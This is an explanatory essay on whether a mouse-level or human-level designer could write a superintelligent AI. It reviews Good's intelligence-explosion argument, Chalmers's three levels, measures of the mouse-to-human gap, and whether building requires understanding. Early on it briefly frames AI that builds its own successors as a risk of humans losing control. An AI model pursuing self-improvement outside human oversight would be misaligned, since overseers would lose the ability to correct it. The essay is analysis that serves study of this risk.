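# Could a Mouse-Level Intelligence Write the Code for a Superintelligent AI?

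## The question and the argument behind it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. One old proposal is that AI systems might build it themselves, each helping to design a better one until the latest is far beyond any person. The mouse thought experiment is an objection to that proposal. A mind with the abilities of a mouse could not write the program for a superintelligence, however long it had. Sceptics hold that an AI trying to design something much more capable than itself would fail for the same reason.

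People can mean two different things by this question. Taken literally, it is about an AI with roughly a mouse's general abilities. The argument is that such an AI couldn't program its successor, so people would have to keep doing the design work until AI was far more capable than a mouse. Taken as an analogy, the question compares humans to mice. The argument is then that a superintelligence would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, and since no mouse could have written a human mind, no human or human-level AI could write a superintelligent one.

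The analogy, if it holds, rules out far more than the literal claim does. Someone can believe a mouse-level AI would be useless as a programmer and still expect human engineers to build a superintelligent AI on their own.

The question matters for catastrophic risk because a weak AI might be able to grow into a dangerous one without people doing the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to fully build its own successors might raise the risk of humans losing control. Other dangers would remain even if a sceptical argument were sound. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can fail to control an AI that does not surpass them in every domain.

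No single text seems to have introduced the image of a mouse writing code. The closest ones use small animals to make other points. A 2017 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, treats "mouse level" as a stage that AI might pass on its way to Einstein's. Little and King, in *Concrete Problems in Human Safety*, a parody of an AI safety paper, write as mice who worry about keeping "human superintelligence" in line with mouse values. These mice are in the same position as people in the analogy, except that they watch primates grow clever and have no part in designing them. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, records that the idea of an AI that learns and improves itself indefinitely had acquired a sceptical label, the "bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build one had failed for half a century. Those failures are a reason for caution about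 the next attempt, but they don't show that such an AI is impossible, which is what the mouse analogy is meant to show.

### Good's argument

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, begins the story of rapid machine self-improvement with Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that thinking machines, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers. The statistician I. J. Good added the mechanism that sceptics now attack. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he proposed that once people have a machine that is "good enough", they can use it to design a better one.

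The classic statement came six years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people and could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

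The argument assumes that a machine that designs better than people do can also design something better than itself, which doesn't obviously follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) justifies this step roughly as follows. Let h be the intelligence of the best machine that people can design. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so its intelligence is at most h. It is a better designer than people are, so it can design a machine above h, and therefore above itself. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine, and to the one after that.

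The comparison works only if "better designer" means one with a higher ceiling. A machine could work faster, more cheaply, or with fewer mistakes than human engineers and still run into the same ceiling, h. Chalmers recognizes that the argument needs a substantive assumption here, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems, and he considers it the most promising point for an opponent to challenge.

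Good's argument also starts from a first designer that is already far above every human being, and it does not cover how that machine comes to exist. Good thought people would build it, and his account of how they might do so contains the closest thing in the early literature to a mouse-level machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggests that the main problem is perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, people could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They would then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was put together, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

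In this scheme, people do all the design work up to Newton and the lizard programs nothing, so Good could grant the literal claim about the mouse and lose nothing. But he has to reject the analogy and hold that people can get from a lizard to something better than Newton. His grounds for this are thin. He treats each gap as a matter of money. He took the same view in 1965, when he answered the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if people could build such a machine at all, doubling the cost would fairly probably give them an ultraintelligent one.

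In his 1962 essay, Good allowed that machine intelligence may have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and in a note he raised the possibility that a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise. His predicted dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1965 he would say only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. The missed dates suggest that he misjudged how hard the first machine would be to build, but they don't affect his conditional argument about what would follow once people had built it.

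### Chalmers's three levels

Good's term "ultraintelligent" covers a wide range of intelligence, and Chalmers divides it more finely. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and "AI+" for artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

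His argument has three steps: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He expects the first step "before long", meaning within centuries, and each of the others "soon after", meaning within decades. All three hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest, or a deliberate ban.

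The rider doesn't answer the mouse analogy, because it covers outside events that prevent a capacity from being used, and a mouse at a keyboard lacks the capacity. A sceptic who presses the analogy is therefore denying one of Chalmers's steps, most naturally the step from AI+ to AI++. The sceptic can even use Chalmers's own measure of the gap, since they agree about its size and disagree only about whether a series of designers, each somewhat more intelligent than the last, can cross it.

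The literal reading doesn't affect any of the three steps, because Chalmers, like Good, has people build the first AI. But Chalmers adds that, in principle, the path to AI++ need not start at the human level. It could start with a system far less intelligent than us, provided that system could improve itself or design better ones, and the systems it produced could do the same. Human beings are the clearest case of a system with that ability, however, and Chalmers finds it "not obvious" that anything less intelligent has it.

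A forum post, *AI self-improvement is possible*, argues more confidently that AI could improve itself starting from below human capabilities, citing human mental development. Human development shows that a weak mind can become a strong one, but it is weaker evidence about programming, because a child does not design its own brain.

### Designers, successors and explosions

In this report, the *designer* is the person, group or AI that does the designing, and the *successor* is the system it produces. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between a designer and the system it is trying to produce. *Design ability* is skill at making better AI systems. It may not increase with general ability, and Chalmers grants that a more intelligent system need not be a better designer. *Mouse-level* means having general abilities comparable to a mouse's. The word "general" matters because a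 program could be hopeless at everything a mouse does well and still write decent code.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which each AI system helps to make a successor that is better at making successors. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that quickly leads to superintelligence. Writers often conflate the two, but the distinction matters here because recursive self-improvement is much easier to achieve. As *It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI* points out, a programmer in the 1970s could have written a program that generates other programs, tests them on some task, and makes random changes in search of better ones, and could then have set it to improve itself. No program of this kind led to an intelligence explosion. A self-improving system may improve very slowly, or stop improving after a few rounds.

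People differ on how much an AI must contribute before the process counts as "recursive", and the choice is a matter of taste. Yang, a researcher quoted by Der Spiegel (2026), sets a high bar. He says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself, whereas people still decide which part of the code today's AI should improve. Under the definition above, the AI only has to help, so the process can begin long before people stop being involved. The interesting question then is how much of the design work the AI is doing.

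Definitions of the intelligence explosion differ on where it starts. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. This fits Good's and Chalmers's accounts, but it would settle the literal question by definition, since a process that began with a mouse-level system could not count as an explosion. It is therefore better to leave the starting point open.

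Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses the word for a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, without specifying a margin. A machine slightly better than the best mathematician, the best lawyer and so on would qualify. Chalmers would call it AI+. The mouse analogy applies very little to such a machine, because it would be only slightly more intelligent than we are. A sceptic who wants to use the analogy therefore needs the more demanding definition.

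### The sceptical argument in three premises

With the terms fixed, the objection comes out as an argument from three premises:

1. The designer stands far below the superintelligence it sets out to produce.
2. A designer can write only what it understands, and it cannot understand a mind far above its own.
3. No series of intermediate designers joins the two, either because a weak designer cannot take the first step or because the steps shrink.

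The conclusion is that the designer will not produce a superintelligence, directly or through its successors.

Let d be the designer's capability, s the superintelligence's, and R(d) the capability of the best successor that a designer at level d can produce. The first premise is that s is far greater than d. The second is that R(d) is at most a little greater than d. The third is that the sequence d, R(d), R(R(d)) and so on never reaches s. This can happen either because R(d) is no greater than d, so improvement never starts, or because the gains shrink so fast that they never add up to the difference between d and s.

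The mouse example illustrates the first two premises but not the third, which is probably why people forget the third. The second premise rules out only designing a mind far above the designer's own. Suppose a designer can understand minds slightly smarter than itself, but nothing beyond that. It writes a slightly smarter successor, which can understand slightly more and writes the next. No designer in this chain writes something far beyond its understanding, yet the last system can be arbitrarily far above the first. So the conclusion does not follow without the third premise.

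A sceptic could try to do without it by strengthening the second premise to say that no mind can understand a mind even slightly more intelligent than itself. That would stop every chain at the first step. But this claim is much stronger, and the mouse example doesn't support it, because the mouse's failure involves an enormous gap in intelligence.

The two readings need different versions of the third premise. For a mouse-level AI, the natural version is that it cannot take the first step. This supposes a *threshold*, a level of design ability below which a system cannot produce anything better than itself. Good's phrase "good enough" in 1959 suggests that he had a similar idea. For human designers, or an AI at our level, failure at the first step is harder to believe, because people do build AI systems and then build better ones, so the sceptic has to say that the gains run out. Neither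 side had much support for its position when the argument took shape. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* notes that nobody had formally modelled the prospect of smarter agencies producing still smarter ones, which means there was no agreed account of how R behaves.

The argument fails without its second premise. If a designer can produce a system that it does not understand, the gap between them is not in itself an obstacle, however wide it is. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has doubted whether people are smart enough for the job, and Good partly agreed. He opens his 1965 paper by saying that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, but a few lines later he says that its designers might not need a detailed knowledge of semantics. He expected an artificial neural network to learn meaning from experience, through positive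 and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, while the engineers found suitable settings by theory and experiment. The designer would then have to understand how to set up the learning, but not necessarily what the machine ends up knowing. The second premise does not distinguish between the two.

The first premise looks the safest. A mouse-level AI is far below superintelligence on anybody's definition, and for human designers the premise is true by Chalmers's definition. The premise is still necessary, because a designer close to superintelligence could stay within the limit in the second premise and write the superintelligence directly, with no intermediate designers. People who think that the step from the best human minds to a superintelligence is short, or that a whole research field with its computers should count as one formidable designer, will reject the premise, and the rest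 of the argument will have little force for them. Chalmers uses a mouse to define the size of the gap, which he can do only because he assumes, as a simplification, that one measure of intelligence applies to every kind of system.

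## What "mouse-level" means and how wide the gap is

The first premise puts the designer far below the superintelligence it is trying to build. The size of the gap depends on how we measure it. We can compare what a mouse and a person can do, how their brains differ, or how much work an engineer would need to get from a machine as intelligent as a mouse to one as intelligent as a person. *The range of human intelligence*, published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes performance from development effort. The distinction matters because two machines built in very similar ways can differ enormously in what they do.

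### Yudkowsky's scale

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known picture of the gap, with intelligence as a horizontal line. He thinks most people imagine a line that runs from the village idiot to Einstein, because other humans are the only minds they deal with socially. On his own line, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all towards the left, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right.

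He measures distance on the scale by how much brain designs differ. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks a chimp's brain differs from the village idiot's far more than Einstein's does. A reader on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, pointed out that mice have all three parts too. If shared parts are the test, the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny, and the scale no longer shows the wide gap between mice and humans that makes the mouse analogy striking.

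The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky answers that the right side belongs to minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter, though he admits that he got these examples from science fiction. Nobody has observed anything to the right of Einstein, where the superintelligence of the first premise would have to be.

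### Performance on tasks

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, at first found the scale convincing and cited the board game Go as evidence. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In March 2016 a program beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Alexander began to doubt the scale in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, after Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected longer records. Chess programs had taken about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best, and Go programs had also improved fairly gradually until the final jump.

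In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding compares chess players by Elo rating, which predicts the results of games. A beginner starts at around 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would rate about 3600. The best human would then be about 700 points below perfect play and over 2,500 above a beginner, the reverse of what Yudkowsky's line would lead one to expect. But chess has a ceiling, since nobody can do better than perfect play, and no one knows whether AI research has a ceiling anywhere near human ability.

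Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein, but he points out that AI crossed it in less than 7% of the field's 75-year history.

Alexander considers several explanations for why the range of human intelligence is so wide. One, from Grace, is that people share a brain design but carry different loads of harmful mutations, so some brains work much better than others. Alexander thinks this leaves too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein.

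Perhaps human brains are instead special-purpose hardware that can play chess only through a clumsy workaround. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game of building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations per second however fast the computer is. On this theory, a bad chess player would be using the brain in the same way, a master would have found a way to use more of its real power, and a mouse would have no general-purpose workaround at all. Driving is a problem for the theory because it draws on abilities that brains evolved for, such as recognising objects and steering around them, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to Alexander to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

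A machine might also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average score falls within the human range. Alexander accepts that this happens but finds it surprising that the average falls there so often.

Alexander thinks the best explanation is that the human range really is immense. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to build something as clever as a chimp could then need fifty more to pass Einstein at the same pace. Alexander calls this shocking, but he also sees bad news in it. If evolution raised our ancestors' intelligence so much in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once it reaches a certain level. That possibility counts against the sceptical view that the gains will run out.

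None of this measures how far apart mice and humans are in performance. Mice can't play chess, as Alexander remarks, so they have no chess rating to compare with ours.

### Brains and evolution

The size of the gap between mice and humans depends on the biological measure used. A mouse's brain is usually estimated to have about 70 million neurons and a human's about 86 billion, roughly 1,200 times as many. Alexander uses the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans, so the human figure is only 15 times the mouse's. He can't decide whether to compare these quotients by ratio or by difference. The step from mouse to chimp is larger by ratio (a factor of five versus three), but the step from chimp to human is larger by difference (five units versus two).

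The human range looks wide again when measured by brain volume. In a sample of 46 men, volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimps have 275 to 500. The largest human brain in the sample was 450 cubic centimetres bigger than the smallest, which was itself only 550 bigger than a large chimp's. Alexander treats volume as a very weak proxy for intelligence, and he expects most harmful mutations to make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

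Evolutionary time is also hard to interpret, because a long interval doesn't necessarily mean a lot of design work. A reader who commented on Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) put the interval from the first mammals to humans at about 100 million years, but guessed that there was no strong selection for intelligence for most of it. If so, the way our brains learn and reason can't have changed much from the general mammalian pattern. Grace doubted this because animals seem to be spread across a range of intelligence. If intelligence were useless below a near-human level, she would expect some animals to have a lot of it and the rest to have none, as with flight.

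### The work of getting from one level to the next

Design work is the most relevant measure of who could write a superintelligence. Grace thinks it is a mistake to infer differences in this ability from the similarity of human brains. People often argue that the slowest and the sharpest people have nearly identical brains, so only a small change separates them, and AI will therefore cross the human range almost instantly.

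She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Some barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic can make one of those fast in an afternoon, since nearly all the design effort for a fast car is already in it. Someone else in the yard is building a vehicle from scratch. It is almost as fast as the slowest rocket car, but its builder may still be two centuries away from a fast one. Similarly, the cleverest people may just have better copies of the same brain design as the rest of us.

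Grace adds a case meant to show that the original reasoning must be flawed. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, and AI passed the level of dead humans years ago, but nobody took that as a sign that it would soon pass living humans. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and said that unintelligent and intelligent brains also differ in important ways that don't show in their structure.

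I.J. Good thought that a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. If Grace is right, the existence of people like Newton is poor evidence for that. Her argument doesn't show that the step from an ordinary baby to a Newton is expensive, though, and it doesn't apply to the step from mouse to human, because a mouse is not a damaged copy of a person.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) estimates the design work needed at the top of the scale. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that works more like a brain than today's large language models do. He thinks that once this kind of AI can do anything impressive, it will take "maybe 0–30 person-years" of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. His estimate excludes the work needed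 to get the new kind of AI to do anything impressive, which he thinks is most of the total.

Byrnes's main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. He sees the human cortex as one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times, and the instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a rather small genome. Not much evolution separates us from chimps, yet we invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. He also thinks language models quickly reach a roughly human level, after which progress becomes harder, because they learn by imitating human text. An AI that had to work everything out for itself would be more like AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and going far beyond that takes little more. Engineers could then add neurons,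 raise the speed and make copies, and he cannot see what would hold them up.

One reader of the essay pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to current systems took years of research. The same reader expected weaker versions of the new AI to arrive first, probably in combination with language models, and estimated that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman level. Another reader suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 separate innovations. Because evolution proceeds by small steps, each innovation was presumably useful by itself, and an AI with only a few of them might be about as capable as an unskilled worker until somebody found the rest. Byrnes replied that an AI with only some of the parts would not count as impressive, because it would do nothing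 that language models can't already do.

This reply defends the estimate partly by moving its starting point. If "impressive" means doing what language models cannot, the starting point moves up whenever language models improve, and the remaining distance shrinks by definition. The substantive disagreement is about whether the brain's method contains one decisive idea or many. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so the figure of 0 to 30 is a guess, as Byrnes admits ("I dunno"). The estimate also assumes that language models will never become superintelligent themselves, which he doesn't argue for in the essay.

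Someone else in the same discussion applied the idea to rodents, and suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights. Evolution since then may have gone into things like growing more blood vessels and preventing brain cancer. An engineer could skip that work by changing one number in a program and buying more processors. Closing a 1,200-fold gap in neurons would then take almost no design work.

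But it would be almost nothing for a human engineer. Person-years measure human work, and a mouse-level AI can't do even one person-year of it. So a low estimate like Byrnes's doesn't make it more likely that a mouse-level AI could write the code, but it would seriously weaken the analogy between humans and mice. A superintelligence could outperform us by as much as we outperform mice, and a small team could still be only a few years' work away from building it.

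### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All these comparisons assume that minds can be ranked on a single scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects this assumption in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. He asks readers to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, by intelligence, and says that no scientific evidence supports any particular order. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. He concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

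That conclusion is too strong, because a system that does better than another at every kind of intellectual work comes out ahead however one weighs the different kinds. A superintelligence comes close to meeting that condition by definition. Kelly's objection is much stronger against comparisons between systems with mixed strengths, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) explains why. Suppose someone lists every type of task, weights each one, and combines a system's results into one score. There is no correct list or set of weights, so the system might score 3.56 under one choice and something very different under another that is just as plausible.

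The two philosophers expect AI to stay "strange", meaning that it will combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. They warn against judging whether a system has general intelligence from a single result, such as an absurd mistake or a high IQ score. They criticize the term "human-level", but "mouse-level" has the same defect, and there is also no agreed list of what mice are good at.

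Vinding objects to the usual analogy, in which AI is to us as we are to chimps. Vinding thinks the difference between chimps and modern humans could arise only once, because humans gained symbolic language and technology that each generation builds on, while chimps have neither. Later improvements, however large, add to something that already exists. Better brains were also not the main cause of these gains, since early humans presumably had roughly our potential but lived without science because they had no culture that could teach it. Vinding says chimps beat us in some individual abilities, such as working memory.

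If this is right, a mouse fails as a programmer because it has no abstract thought at all, not because of the size of the gap between it and the program. People do have abstract thought, so the mouse's failure would tell us little about our own prospects. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson making this point about goldfish, which he thinks fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension. A sceptic could reply that we may also lack something we cannot name, just as a mouse could not have named language as what it lacked. No one can rule this out, but a sceptic who relies on it is no longer arguing from the example of the mouse.

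### General ability and design ability

The AI researcher Toby Walsh separates two abilities that the single scale combines: being intelligent enough to do a task, and being able to improve your intelligence at it. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) accepts that machines will probably become superhuman, and doubts only that they will improve themselves at a runaway pace. He considers this distinction one of his strongest arguments. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had by then made computers much better at recognising speech and identifying objects, but this did not make deep learning itself any better. People improved the algorithms, slowly and with effort. Walsh sees the same thing in humans, who find it much easier to get better at a particular skill than at learning in general.

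Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a superintelligence, by definition, surpasses people in every domain, including computer science and AI research, so it could improve its successor up to whatever limits exist. He adds that nobody knows whether such improvement is possible, so he calls Walsh's argument probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion.

Yampolskiy's reply works only for a system that is already superintelligent. Below that level, a system can be strong in general ability and weak in design ability, or the reverse, so we can infer little about what a designer can produce from its general ability. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that can imagine a greater mind but can't make it, and one that can make a greater mind but isn't self-aware enough to imagine it. The capability of a designer's best successor, R(d), should therefore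 depend on design ability, and d can represent design ability only if the two abilities rise together.

Walsh's evidence is also dated. A speech recogniser could not improve its own algorithm because recognising speech has nothing to do with writing algorithms. A language model that writes code has some of the skill needed to improve its own algorithm, since learning algorithms are code. But a model could be very good at writing programs that someone has described and still be poor at judging which changes to a learning algorithm are worth trying.

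### A programmer that cannot pick up a seed

Consider such a model, one that writes good code and fails at things any mouse does with ease. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that AI systems still struggle to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and to perform feats of manual dexterity. A mouse finds its way through a cluttered shed, picks up a seed and turns it over in its paws. Whether the model is above or below "mouse-level" depends on which ability one has in mind:

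| Ability | The model compared with a mouse | What an AI exactly at the mouse's level could program |
|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | Below | Anything or nothing: dexterity tells us nothing about programming |
| Finding its way through a cluttered place | Probably below | Anything or nothing, for the same reason |
| Chess | Above, since mice can't play | Unclear: plenty of good programmers play no chess |
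| Writing code | Far above | Nothing |
| Improving learning algorithms | Above, if it can do this at all | Nothing, so it would have no successor |

Whether to count dexterity is a choice of weights, and leaving it out makes the model look most impressive. Counting it may be unfair, though, because the program has no hands. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this kind of judgement to putting a server in the desert without power and calling it stupid. Averaging all the rows would be no better, because the result would depend on how many rows of each kind the table includes.

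The literal claim about a mouse-level AI is therefore either trivial or unsupported. If "mouse-level" describes the AI's whole range of abilities, the claim is true by definition, because mice can't write code. If it describes only the AI's movement or its grasp of its surroundings, the claim doesn't follow, as the example of the language model shows. The first premise depends on the gap in design ability, and on that scale a mouse scores zero. Human engineers and the AI systems that help them score above zero, but the example of the mouse doesn't show how much more ability they would need.

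## Whether a designer must understand what it builds

According to the second premise, a designer can write only what it understands, and it cannot understand a mind far above its own. But people can make things work without understanding why. Bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. They couldn't have explained why dough rises, but they knew how to make it rise and could taste which of two loaves was better.

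"Understanding" can mean knowing how the finished system works, as a biologist knows what yeast does to sugar. It can mean knowing a procedure that produces the system, as a baker knows a recipe. Or it can mean being able to recognise a better system once it exists, as someone who can't bake can still tell which loaf tastes better. The premise uses the word twice, and the argument is valid only if the word means the same thing both times.

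### Knowing how the finished system works

*Flesh and Machines* (Brooks, 2002) retells a story close to the mouse thought experiment. Patrick Winston, who taught artificial intelligence at MIT, liked to tell his undergraduates about the pet raccoon he had as a boy in Illinois. The raccoon was dexterous enough to undo mechanical fasteners and get at food meant to be out of reach, but it never occurred to Winston to wonder whether raccoons might one day build a robot raccoon as capable as themselves. He wanted the students to consider that they might be less clever than they thought.

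The raccoon has an easier task than the mouse, because it only has to build its equal. If people are in the raccoon's position, they can't build even a human-level AI, so they can't build the first machine that Good's argument requires. Brooks wonders whether a stronger relative of Gödel's theorem on the limits of mathematical proof might show that no life-form can understand itself well enough to build a copy in a different technology. He calls this a bit of a stretch and offers no proof. He adds that someone smarter than us could still work out how we function and build the machine.

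Brooks's medical example is more persuasive. A patient, JT, suffered a brain haemorrhage and afterwards could still tell colours apart and complete phrases such as "green with envy", but he could not connect the colours with the words. He named only about half the colour patches on a screen correctly, and he picked the right pencil for about three-quarters of the familiar objects he had to colour in. Psychologists tested him over several years and he didn't improve, even though one would expect him to relearn the colours. Brooks asks how many such deficits all of us have without noticing. An idea that no human can think might be obvious to a species with slightly different wiring.

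That may well be true, but if JT had a meter that printed the name of any colour it was pointed at, he could colour in every drawing correctly without any change to his brain. People routinely use instruments to do what their brains cannot, so a limit on what we can grasp does not necessarily limit what we can make.

Brooks expresses the doubt more loosely on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Rodney Brooks* episode, where he says that machines can certainly think, because people are machines and people think, but that maybe we are "just not smart enough to build stuff like us". In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compares current AI to aeroplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon. No improvement to aeroplanes will get anyone there, so somebody has to invent the rocket. He adds that nobody in this analogy knows how strong the gravity is, and that on an Earth four times as wide as ours,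 chemical rockets might never be powerful enough.

Brooks's essay, written around 2020, argues for uncertainty. He says that two hundred years ago no one could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets could reach the Moon. A sceptic who wants to defend the second premise also needs a reason to think that people will fail.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most direct reply on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, they write that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. They add that AI's recent successes came from gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. People can use it without understanding intelligence.

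If understanding means knowing how the finished system works, these two cases refute the claim that a designer can write only what it understands, but they don't show that ignorance is harmless. Natural selection had an enormous amount of time and no goal. Gradient descent is the better example because people chose it to reach a goal, but its success so far does not guarantee that it will lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that understanding may be useful in practice.

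The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) goes further in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*. He thinks people already make technology they understand so poorly that they can model it only as an adversary. He sees this as a reason to worry about the consequences, but expects progress to continue anyway.

The other half of the premise, that nobody can understand a mind far above their own, also has a counterexample, at least in chess. Brooks describes a chess program from the mid-1960s that looked at a few hundred positions per second. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked at 200 million, and Brooks considers the two programs not very different otherwise. Kasparov said Deep Blue played as though it had a plan, but it had no planning stage, only a very deep and fast search. Its programmers knew how the search worked because they had written it,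 yet they could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. People can therefore understand how a system works and still be far worse than the system at what it does. However, a chess program is a long way from a general mind, and most of what people would want to understand about a superintelligence has no equivalent in chess.

### Knowing a procedure that produces it

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has an objection that doesn't depend on explaining the finished system. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang's 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* argues against the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang imagines a human-equivalent AI that does a century's worth of work. He argues that this need not produce a smarter AI, because that requires a research breakthrough,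 and a great deal of competent programming doesn't necessarily add up to one.

This is a better argument than the raccoon argument, because any deliberate designer needs a procedure. It also fits the distinction between writing code and knowing which changes to a learning algorithm are worth trying. But Chiang concludes only that success isn't guaranteed. Most researchers could work for a hundred years without making a major breakthrough, yet breakthroughs still happen because many people look for them and read one another's work.

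Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), guesses at the value of the extra time in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers, they would spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and he guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. If only the computers became a thousand times faster, he would expect a factor of 5 at most. He has no data for either figure, but they show why a century of thought inside a machine might be worth much less than a century of research in the world, and still be worth a lot.

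Chiang also assumes that a smarter AI needs a breakthrough, but the history of chess programs suggests that this isn't always true. Going from examining a few hundred positions per second to 200 million took a great deal of engineering but, by Brooks's account, no fundamentally new idea about how to play. De Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, agrees with most of Chiang's essay but thinks one faulty assumption undermines all of it, and replies that "there is more than one way to Rome". Nobody knows whether general intelligence resembles chess in this respect, and Brooks doubts that more computing power alone would be enough.

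Brooks suspects that researchers are missing some piece of mathematics about living systems. He asks us to imagine giving a working computer to scientists in a society that has electricity but has never invented computers. However long they measured the signals on its wires, he thinks they would have to invent the idea of computation before they could explain what the machine was doing. After that, they would progress quickly and eventually build their own computers.

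Here Brooks does think that building depends on understanding, but he also thinks a mathematician from the late nineteenth century could learn the basics of computation in a few days. If the missing idea about intelligence is like that, the hard part is finding it, and once one person has found it, thousands of ordinary engineers can use it. What a designer can build then depends on what others can teach it as well as what it could discover alone, though a mouse could never be taught the idea of computation.

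A designer can also come to understand something by building it. In a 2015 lecture, Winston said that as an engineer he doesn't think he really understands a thing unless he can build it, and that building it raises issues he would never have thought about otherwise. On this view, people may come to understand intelligence by building systems that have some of it.

### Recognising a better one

A designer with a procedure also has to know whether the result is an improvement. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet has a useful example, though he uses it to make a different point. Someone in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner could not tell that it was a good way to cool a house, because they would not know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. But they would feel the cold at once if they were in a room with the machine running.

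Judging a design is therefore much harder than judging a result. A designer who cannot judge a design may still be able to build several versions, test them and keep the one that works best. How well this works depends on the task. Anyone who can count can tell who won a game of Go, even if they could never have found the winning moves. This is one reason AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, could go from nothing to far above the best humans in three days.

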